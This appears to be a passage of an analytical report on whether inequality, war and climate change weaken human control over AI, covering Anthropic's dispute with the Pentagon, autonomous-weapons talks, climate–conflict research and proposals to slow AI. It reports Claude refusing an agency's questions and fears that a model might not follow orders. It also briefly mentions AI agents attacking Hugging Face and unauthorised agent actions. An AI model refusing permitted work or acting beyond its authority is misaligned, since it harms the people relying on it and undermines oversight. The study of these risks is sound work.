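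On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) confirms that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation. Anthropic sued under two laws and received different rulings.

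In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, but the majority in Washington held that the law in its case does not. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that the model might not cooperate in the middle of an operation.

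Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Both sides say they are defending human control. Anthropic objects to a weapon that could kill the wrong people with nobody there to stop it, while the Pentagon objects to a tool that might stop carrying out its commanders' orders because a company has built in its own restrictions. A lawyer quoted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point, since nobody elected Anthropic. But his argument works only if the law sets adequate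 limits, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the reliability of the AI models the Pentagon uses.

The dispute offers two pieces of evidence for premise 5. First, war made a court more reluctant to intervene, at least for a time. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgment "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Second, competition weakened Anthropic's refusal, as OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply AI for classified military networks. Companies' refusals have so far changed the Pentagon's suppliers more than its capabilities. In 2018, for example, Google left Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting software, after its employees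 protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments could set limits that apply to every supplier. For more than a decade they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what would come next. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

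The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But Guterres had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

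The result is a clear case of the pacing problem, but slow procedure only partly explains it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. However, major military powers had not consented to be bound by it.

Even a binding treaty might leave out much of the AI now used in war. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a ban would not cover Maven as long as an officer approves each strike. The laws of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, already apply to both autonomous weapons and systems like Maven.

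### Have rivals agreed to limits before?

Rivals have often accepted limits on weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1995, members of the convention that now covers the Geneva talks banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Countries can also work around a veto. When talks on landmines under the convention stalled in the 1990s, a group of governments negotiated a separate ban, which they signed in 1997.

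These precedents show that rivals can reach agreements, but AI is a harder case. Other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away, whereas a software update might remove a weapon's need for human approval without any visible change. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up because armies had little use for them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia began to leave it because they feared an invasion. This supports premise 5, since the threat of war led them to abandon a limit they had observed for years.

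### Do armies want weapons they can't control?

Armies have good reasons to want machines that follow orders. A weapon that doesn't may kill its own side's soldiers or start an unwanted fight. Armies also have long experience of testing equipment and assigning responsibility for its use. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on the fear that Claude might not follow instructions.

This is a strong reason to doubt that generals would deploy a system they expect to disobey. It protects less against systems that work in tests but fail in battle, where the enemy is trying to confuse them. A commander who is losing may also accept a risk they would have rejected a month earlier.

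Even if automated weapons follow orders, people could lose control of them when they interact with an enemy's weapons. Two armies' systems could react to each other and escalate a border incident, much as trading programs reacted to each other and worsened the flash crash of 2010. Nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a war the way the exchange could pause trading for everyone.

### War and the supply of chips

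War might also slow AI down. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, make most of the world's most advanced chips, and an invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. The stock of computing power for AI has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold in two years. If chip deliveries stopped completely for that long, developers would have to manage with what they already had, and testers and lawmakers would gain time to catch up.

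But existing chips would keep working, and developers could still find better ways to use them. Governments at war would probably take many of the chips for military use, and have less time for tests and less patience with courts. A shortage that hurt one side more could lengthen the other side's lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader safer, but only if enmity stays the same. If the lead grew from 0.1 to 0.2 while war raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would still be 0.2, and the chance of disaster would still be 80 per cent.

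## How could climate change weaken control over AI?

Climate change can weaken control over AI only indirectly, through how people respond to it. A drought doesn't make a model harder to test or switch off, but it might lead people to go to war and hand more decisions to machines. Governments might also spend so much money and attention on disasters that they neglect AI, or become desperate enough to adopt powerful technology before anyone has checked it. Researchers have tested the link between climate and conflict many times, but they have hardly tested the other steps.

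### Does a hotter climate cause more conflict?

*Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies that compared places with themselves over time. Comparing Nigeria in hot years with Nigeria in cooler years, rather than with Norway, avoids most of the risk of confusing the effect of climate with other differences between countries. The paper also excluded results that held income constant, because heat can make people poorer, and if poverty then leads to violence, holding income constant hides part of the effect.

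They measured climate in standard deviations, which reflect how much the weather in a place normally varies. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, conflict between groups rose by 14 per cent in the median study, and by 11 per cent when they gave more weight to precise results. Violence between individuals rose by 4 per cent in the median study. All 27 modern estimates for temperature linked hotter weather to more violence.

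In *One effect to rule them all?*, Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 colleagues (2014) objected that many of the studies overlapped because they covered the same African countries, that the selection favoured strong results, and that an average across land seizures, riots and civil wars has no clear meaning. They repeated the analysis for civil conflict alone, using the previous year's climate, and could not rule out an effect of zero.

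In their reply, *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel said that the critics had mistaken the spread of individual results for uncertainty about the average. This is a fair point, since pupils in a large school may differ in height by half a metre even if we know their average to the nearest centimetre. But the spread still matters for predicting what will happen in a particular country. They also identified a coding error. In *Climate and conflict* (2014), Buhaug and Nordkvelle admitted the error, called it minor and stood by their main objections.

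| Estimate | What it covers | Rise in conflict per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013 | All group conflict | 11% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, 2014 | Civil conflict, previous year's climate | 3.5% |
| Hsiang, Burke and Miguel's reply, 2014 | Civil conflict, current and previous year's climate | 4% |
| Burke and colleagues, 2025 | All group conflict, temperature only | About 5% |

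The last row comes from *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), a talk based on 47 studies of group conflict. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2013 paper, and its new estimate is about half the old one. The critics were right to doubt the size of the effect, but the effect still appears now that there is twice as much research. The 2013 paper projected that most inhabited places would warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. If each standard deviation increases group conflict by 5 per cent, that warming would mean roughly 10 to 20 per cent more conflict, provided people respond to heat as they have in the past.

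### What eleven experts thought

A percentage increase doesn't show how important climate is compared with other causes of war. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) asked 11 experts to make that comparison. The panel included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the most vocal opponents in the earlier dispute, according to New Security Beat. Each expert gave a six-to-eight-hour interview, and the group then met for two days.

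Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They ranked climate low on a list of 16 causes, well below poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. On average, they put the chance that warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 13 per cent for 2°C and 26 per cent for 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

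In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme objects that the experts were judging climate in general, not human-caused climate change, so their estimate for the past century includes the effects of natural droughts and heatwaves. The share due to human emissions must therefore be smaller, but nobody asked the experts how much smaller. The experts were also judging existing studies, so their answers add no new evidence about wars.

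The Syrian civil war shows how hard it is to isolate that share. In *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, Hsiang and Burke (2025) started from an earlier finding that human-caused warming had probably intensified the drought of 2007–10. Because they couldn't observe Syria without the drought, they used the average effect of drought on conflict around the world. They concluded that climate change had a discernible effect on the risk of conflict but was unlikely to explain most of it. Hulme, who examined the case with three colleagues, thinks the evidence for calling it a climate war is thin.

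### Civil wars and frontier developers

Even if climate change strongly affected civil wars, that would have little effect on control over frontier AI. The rivalry that puts pressure on developers is mainly between the United States and China, and Mach and colleagues deliberately left wars between countries out of their study. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel note that civil war is rare in rich countries and doesn't depend strongly on climate there. Burke and colleagues found that in Africa, heat has a far smaller effect on armed conflict in countries with higher incomes. Climate therefore affects violence most clearly in countries that have almost no influence over how companies build frontier models.

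Civil wars can still weaken control over particular weapons. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. Warming could also worsen relations between powerful states, for instance between India and Pakistan over the rivers they share, but none of these studies measures that effect.

### Can disasters distract governments from AI?

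The best-known argument that climate change could overwhelm institutions is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It says that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes, and it proposes studying how damage might spread through food supplies, economies and political systems. About 30 million people today live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. The paper projects that, in a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion people would live in such places by 2070. Those places would include parts of two nuclear-armed states and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

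A collapsing government could lose control of its weapons, its laboratories or the data centres on its territory. American companies are building some data centres in the Gulf, which is already extremely hot. But the Gulf states are rich enough to cool the data centres and protect their officials from the heat.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study such scenarios but think that reports by the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, already overemphasise them. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry that the research could spread hopelessness and so discourage action. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Extreme warming looks less likely than it once did. The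 IPCC now thinks that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C, though *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats to human survival, warns that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks leave much uncertainty. *Climate Endgame* is a research agenda, so it gives reasons to investigate whether institutions would fail under the strain but no evidence that they would.

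Money is unlikely to be the main problem, because a country can rebuild a flooded city and still afford to test AI models. The insurer Munich Re put the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at about $320 billion. Britain set up the body that became AISI with £100 million, less than a two-thousandth of that sum.

A series of climate disasters might weaken control over AI by pushing it out of the news. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found in 2007 that the American government was less likely to send relief when other big news, such as the Olympics, competed for coverage. However, the officials who draft technology law rarely manage emergencies, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, during a pandemic that took up more attention than any flood or drought has.

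Disasters can strengthen or weaken cooperation. The tsunami of December 2004 struck two regions with long-running civil wars. In Aceh, Indonesia, the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement within eight months, while Sri Lanka was back at war by 2006. An earthquake caused the tsunami, but a severe storm might have similarly mixed effects. Mach and colleagues also note that people sometimes respond to a shortage of resources by cooperating to share them.

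### Would desperate governments take more risks?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that people suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to try anything, which would make it harder to persuade them to slow down a risky technology that might help. He offers no evidence for this, and his own estimates suggest that such a gamble would be terrible.

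He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He also guesses that each extra year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point. For climate change, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe per century, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. Building the AI ten years early to escape climate change would therefore avoid 0.01 percentage points of risk and add 10. These figures are very rough, but the added risk is a thousand times the avoided risk. A government facing crop failures might still build it early, because it would also care about disasters far smaller than human extinction.

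There is no direct evidence that climate damage makes governments careless with AI. The pandemic is a partial test of how governments treat new technology in an emergency, and most kept their main safeguard. American and European regulators approved vaccines unusually quickly but still waited for trials with tens of thousands of people. Russia, which wanted to be first, approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial had begun.

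Solar geoengineering is a more obvious temptation for a government desperate about the climate. It would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, but it could have serious side effects. No government has deployed it on a large scale, and Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after an American start-up released test balloons there. Governments have been cautious so far, but the damage from warming is still much smaller than it may become.

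Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in technology companies, has nevertheless made the argument from desperation about AI. He said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. He was talking about AI's energy use, not safety tests, but someone could easily use the same reasoning against safety rules.

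### How AI affects the climate

AI also contributes to climate change. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of world demand, and 485 TWh in 2025. The agency projects about 945 TWh for 2030, just under 3 per cent of world demand. AI accounts for only part of this electricity use, because data centres also store photographs, run websites and process payments. In July 2026 Guterres called on AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030, as L'Orient Today reported in *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

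AI might also prevent more emissions than it causes. In "Green and intelligent" (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year. For example, it could help grids use more wind and solar power, or help companies develop better substitutes for meat. They expect data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year, so even the smallest saving would be twice the largest increase. But data centres add emissions as soon as they run on fossil fuels, whereas the savings require power companies, farmers and drivers to change what they do. The estimate also leaves out uses of AI that raise emissions, such as helping oil companies find and extract more oil.

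In either case, the effect on control over AI would be tiny. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so ten years of extra emissions at Stern's highest figure would add less than 0.01°C. On this scale, AI can't noticeably weaken human control by heating the planet and causing wars.

### When electricity runs short

Limits on energy could help people keep control by slowing AI down. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. A developer that can't get a connection may have to postpone a new data centre, which gives testers and lawmakers more time.

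The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 14 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, doubling roughly every five years. The stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. More efficient chips can make up part of the difference, as can giving AI a larger share of data centres' electricity, though that share can't exceed 100 per cent. If computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, electricity may well become the tighter limit.

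A pause in one state does little to slow AI development, however, because developers can build elsewhere or generate their own power, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. A shortage of electricity doesn't make developers more careful either. A company with too little computing power might cut its safety research before it cuts work on its next product.

### A weaker link than inequality or war

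Premise 6 has much less support than premises 4 and 5, which are supported by at least a few real cases, such as the spending against Alex Bores and the appeals court's wartime deference to the Pentagon. There is no comparable case in which climate damage led a government to drop a rule on AI or a developer to skip a test. The best-supported route is through conflict, but the evidence for it mostly concerns civil wars in poor countries, and even there climate is a minor cause.

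Timing also makes climate change less important for this argument. On current policies, the world will probably reach 2°C of warming around the middle of the century. If AI advances as quickly as some developers expect, people will have kept or lost control over it well before then. Climate change could matter more if AI takes several decades to become dangerous, but people would then also have those decades to develop better ways to control it.

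## Do these dangers multiply one another?

Inequality, war and climate change may each weaken control over AI, though the evidence that climate change does so is thin. These dangers may multiply, doing more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, but they may also only add up, or occur together because they share a cause. People who list them together often believe that they multiply.

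In a small town, the harms from house fires and car crashes add up. Each kills a few people a year, and safer roads don't prevent fires. Blocked roads and dead phone lines can share a cause, such as storms that bring down both trees and cables, but clearing the roads won't repair the phones. Blocked roads and fires multiply each other's harm, because a fire kills more people when the fire engine arrives late.

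Two dangers that share a cause can strike together more often than independent ones, even if neither makes the other more likely. This is easy to mistake for multiplication. Suppose each danger strikes in one year out of ten. If they are independent, both strike in 1 per cent of years, and at least one strikes in 19 per cent. If a single cause always brings both, they strike together in 10 per cent of years, and the other 90 per cent are free of them. The bad years are worse than if the dangers were independent, but there are fewer of them.

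### An invented example

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and three risk factors then appear. All the numbers here are invented.

| Risk factors | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| Three that each add half a percentage point | 2.5% | 22% |
| Three that each multiply the risk by 1.5 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Two that multiply it by 1.5 and one that halves it | 1.1% | 11% |

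With only one factor, adding and multiplying would give the same risk, 1.5 per cent a year. The results differ when there are several factors or when the underlying risk changes. If better safety research cut the underlying risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, three factors would still leave a risk of 1.6 per cent a year if they add, but only about 0.3 per cent if they multiply. Someone who thinks AI is almost harmless therefore has little reason to worry about conditions that multiply its danger.

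In the last row, reversing the effect of one factor brings the total almost back to where it started. We therefore need to know the direction of each effect, not only that the dangers are connected.

### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known account of risk factors in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He borrowed the idea from public health. Researchers can divide all illness by disease, but they can also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking isn't a disease, yet it contributes to many. Ord asks the same question about existential catastrophes:

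contribution of a factor = risk as things stand − risk with the factor removed

A condition that lowers the risk is a security factor, a term explained in *Existential risk factor*, an online reference entry.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and has suggested that eliminating great-power war might reduce that risk by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. But he puts the direct risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 percentage points, so most of war's contribution must come from making other dangers worse, such as engineered pandemics or AI, which he considers the largest danger at about one in ten.

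When factors multiply a risk, their individual contributions can't be added to find their combined effect. If three factors each multiply the risk by 1.5, removing any one of them cuts it by a third. Three campaigns against different factors could therefore each truthfully claim a third of the danger, but removing all three factors would still leave the original 1 per cent.

Nobody can check the effect of a great-power war on total risk the way epidemiologists check the effect of smoking, which would require comparing many worlds that had such a war with many that didn't. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord warning readers not to take his estimates as completely objective or precise. He said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. Even a tenfold error would matter here, because if the total risk were ten times smaller, war's tenth of it would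 be less than 0.2 percentage points.

Indirect evidence could support or weaken his view. If war makes AI more dangerous, we would expect developers to skip more safety tests and near misses to become more common when relations between governments get worse. If neither happened during several serious crises, a contribution as large as a tenth would be hard to defend.

### What is a polycrisis?

The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the Davos meeting of business and political leaders in January 2023. Critics called it a buzzword, and the historian Niall Ferguson thought it was just another name for history.

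In 2024 Michael Lawrence and Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, published a more exact definition with four co-authors. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems, such as energy, food and finance, that are causally entangled in a way that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Crises that merely happen at the same time don't qualify. The harm that entangled crises do together must differ from the sum of the harm they would have done separately, and will usually exceed it.

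Their model of a single crisis combines a slow stress with a sudden trigger. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, banks had spent years trading opaque securities based on overvalued houses, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers was the trigger. Crises can then affect one another in several ways:

- One event can trigger several crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions did in energy and food.
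- A crisis can add to a stress elsewhere, as the pandemic did when it worsened inequality.
- Two crises can feed each other. Economic turmoil may bring nationalist leaders to power, who withdraw from international cooperation and so deepen the turmoil.

The first of these is a shared cause, so evidence of a polycrisis isn't necessarily evidence that dangers multiply.

Crises can worsen each other without the damage growing indefinitely. Suppose an economic crisis costs $100 billion, and the political reaction to it causes further damage worth 20 per cent of that. This damage provokes another reaction, again worth 20 per cent of the damage before it, and so on. The total is 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + ..., or $125 billion. If each round caused half as much damage as the one before, the total would be $200 billion. The total would grow without limit only if each round caused at least as much damage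 as the last. Lawrence and colleagues describe several feedback loops that they think are forming, but they don't estimate how much damage each round would cause relative to the last.

To confirm that a particular polycrisis exists, researchers would have to trace how one crisis caused or worsened another, and then show that the combined harm differed from the sum of the separate harms. The second task is much harder, because nobody can observe 2022 with the war in Ukraine but without the pandemic. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that the connections are poorly understood and present their work as a research programme.

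AI has only a small part in that programme so far. The 2024 paper mentions AI as an upheaval in the world's information system with unclear consequences, and none of the loops in the paper includes a loss of control over machines. The Cascade Institute has since studied how AI and its infrastructure are changing the risks to Canadian financial institutions, a narrower question that should be easier to test.

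### The most interconnected risk

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks inequality as the most interconnected global risk for the second year running, closely followed by an economic downturn. This seems to support the idea that inequality makes other dangers worse. The Forum based the ranking on a survey of leaders and experts in its own network, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025.

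The Forum used 1,302 responses. About 38 per cent came from people in business and 24 per cent from academics, with most of the rest from civil society, governments and international organisations. More than half of the respondents lived in Europe or North America, and fewer than 6 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

Only 934 people answered the question about connections. The Forum showed each of them ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33, and asked them to pick up to five other risks that each one was likely to trigger. On average, therefore, at most about 280 people judged the consequences of each risk.

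The Forum then counted how often people had linked each risk to another, in either direction. If 200 people said that inequality causes other problems, they would add as much to its score as 200 people who said that other problems cause inequality. A risk could therefore rank first even if people saw it only as an effect of other risks. In the preface, the Forum nevertheless describes inequality as "fuelling other global risks", which this count can't establish.

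The survey measures what people believe about causes. Respondents didn't have to give evidence or estimate how strong a link was. Many may have absorbed their opinions from the same sources, including the previous year's report, which also put inequality first. The published map leaves out any link that fewer than 25 per cent of respondents chose. This removes eccentric answers, but it would also remove a real connection that only a few specialists knew about.

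Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey published in January did not always rate highly connected risks as severe. They ranked inequality seventh in severity over both the next two years and the next ten. They ranked harm from AI 30th out of 33 over two years but fifth over ten. They answered about ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the two-year ranking might be quite different now.

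A survey like this can still be useful because people who run companies and ministries may notice connections that no database covers, which researchers can then investigate. The Forum calls the exercise a perception survey and says that its report doesn't offer predictions. It is a mistake to cite the result as proof that inequality causes the other risks.

### Counting one cause several times

The Forum lists inequality, unemployment, debt, economic downturn, and weak public services and social protection as separate risks. They overlap so much that some of the links between them may exist mostly by definition. Splitting economic hardship into several entries makes each one look well connected.

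The same mistake can inflate a list of factors that weaken control over AI. In the invented example, if someone counts great-power rivalry, nationalism and the decline of international cooperation as three factors that each multiply the risk by 1.5, they get a yearly risk of 3.4 per cent. If all three are names for one factor, the risk is 1.5 per cent.

A subtler mistake is to treat a cause and its effect as separate multipliers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of war in a given year, and war multiplies the risk from AI by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The average risk is then 1.10 per cent. If climate change raises the chance of war to 22 per cent, the average risk from AI rises to 1.11 per cent, a relative increase of less than 1 per cent. Treating climate change as another factor of 1.5 would overstate its effect more than fiftyfold.

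Defenders of the warning can reply that the overlap is only partial. Inequality may weaken rules through campaign money, while war can leave officers too little time to judge a machine's advice. These harms arise in different ways, and a country could suffer both. The reply is sound as long as each factor is counted only for the harm it causes separately. Even then, the effects may not fully multiply. If rivalry has already made an agreement on AI impossible, nationalism caused by a drought can't reduce the chances of one any further.

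### Claims that nothing could refute

The claim that "everything is connected" fits any outcome, so it doesn't help predict which one to expect. For example, a war might lead governments to abandon their AI rules, which would multiply the dangers, or it might frighten them into signing a treaty. The dangers would have interacted either way.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, argues that warnings about AI, even those that leave out war and climate change, rarely explain step by step how today's systems could lead to a catastrophe. To address this, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and its consequences for each of six risks, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk, and maps the path between them. The paper also separates direct effects from second-order ones, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment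 caused by AI.

A similar map for inequality might have four steps: rich owners pay for a campaign, the campaign defeats a safety law, a developer skips a test the law would have required, and the developer releases a dangerous model that the test would have caught. Each step could turn out to be false, so the claim is testable. Each added step also makes the whole chain less likely. If the first step had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and each later step had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent. But there may be many such chains, and a map of one doesn't show how much they matter together.

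Homer-Dixon and two colleagues answered the backlash against "polycrisis" by arguing that the idea can motivate urgent research into how crises interact. That is a good defence of a vague idea at an early stage. Doctors, for example, suspected that smoking was harmful long before they could explain how. But their argument justifies funding the research and doesn't show what the research will find.

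### Dangers that reduce other dangers

People who look for connections between dangers mostly look for ways one makes another worse. The Forum asked only which risks were likely to trigger others, so nobody could say that one risk makes another less likely. An economic downturn, for example, can reduce pollution. In 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent.

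A disaster can also make people more careful. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments on both sides adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. AI incidents may have similar effects. The attack on Hugging Face did some damage, but it also led OpenAI to pause some training and Anthropic to search its records for break-ins it had missed.

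Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis sometimes dampens another, but they concentrate on crises that make each other worse because these can quickly overwhelm the institutions meant to contain them. This is a sensible way to decide what to study first, but not to estimate the total danger, since a researcher who records only the harmful links will always conclude that dangers multiply. Whether a crisis dampens or worsens others can also depend on its size. A small accident may lead to better rules, while a large war may destroy the institutions that would have written them.

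### How could anyone measure an interaction?

Medicine offers a good model. In 1979 the American researchers Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared asbestos workers with other men, and smokers with men who had never smoked. They found these yearly death rates from lung cancer per 100,000 men:

| | Never smoked | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos | 58 | 602 |

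If the two dangers had added up, about 170 out of every 100,000 smoking asbestos workers would have died of lung cancer each year. If they had fully multiplied, the figure would have been about 634. The actual rate was close to the multiplied figure, although later studies have often found a weaker interaction. The researchers could distinguish adding from multiplying because they had data on all four groups, including men exposed to neither danger, and because lung cancer was common enough to count.

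A general loss of control over AI has never happened, so researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as unauthorised actions by AI agents. Suppose developers with little competition and strict inspection had 10 such incidents per million tasks, and that fierce competition or weak inspection alone raised the rate to 15. With both, the rate would be 20 if the effects added and 22.5 if they multiplied. To have even a 50 per cent chance of telling these apart, researchers would need about 40 million tasks from each of the four groups of developers, and about 2,500 incidents in total. Developers could supply that much data only if they all recorded incidents in the same way, including minor ones.

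Even then, companies that face fierce competition may differ in other ways from those that don't. Sudden changes would help researchers with this problem, such as a court striking down a safety rule in one country while it stays in force elsewhere. They could compare the same company before and after the change and see whether the effect was larger when a rival was close behind.

The Forum could also improve its survey by asking respondents how likely a serious AI accident is by 2030 if there is a war between great powers, and how likely if there isn't. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show whether respondents think war raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. Researchers could then check how well the same people had forecast smaller events.

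A quicker method would be an experiment in which volunteers manage the release of an imaginary AI model. Researchers could tell half of them that a rival is about to overtake them, tell half of each group that nobody will inspect their work, and count how many people in each of the four resulting groups skip the final safety test. Suppose 10 per cent skip it under neither pressure and 20 per cent under either one alone. The share under both would be 30 per cent if the effects add and 40 per cent if they multiply. About 1,000 volunteers would give an even chance of detecting that difference. However, volunteers with no company to lose may be more careful than people who have one.

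## Would slowing AI or sharing its gains help?

If speed endangers human control over AI, slowing AI should reduce the danger, and if inequality does, sharing the gains should help. Whether these remedies work is therefore a rough test of those premises. It is rough because a good remedy can fail when people apply it badly, and a remedy can work without removing the cause. For example, aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

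### Pausing and slowing

In the earlier calculation, people began with four times the control they needed. Required control doubled every 4 months and available control doubled every 12, so the surplus was gone after a year. Slowing AI would change that result as follows.

| Change | Time until required control catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| AI stands still for two weeks, then grows as before | About 12 months and 3 weeks |
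| Required control doubles every 8 months | 48 months |
| Required control doubles every 8 months and available control every 24 | 24 months |
| Required control doubles every 12 months | Never |

A single pause gains only slightly more time than it lasts, because growth then resumes at the old rate. Halving the speed of AI progress gains three years, but it would gain only one if it also halved the growth of available control. That could happen because safety researchers learn from studying capable models and use them to supervise others. Parliaments and courts don't depend on better models, so they would gain the most from a slowdown.

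Companies could also catch up after a pause. If they stopped training for a year but kept adding computing power at the recent rate, they would start again with more than three times as much as when they stopped. A lasting slowdown would probably have to limit computing power too.

### Calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They left open when to use such tools and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated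 research* points out, did not call for a pause.

Others want development to stop altogether. An earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a moratorium on superintelligence and drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, urged Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

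Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more than the July letter did. He wants developers to slow the rate at which their models improve, starting now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI has begun to help build its own successors, and more capable agents than those that attacked Hugging Face could do far greater damage. He proposes three steps:

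1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
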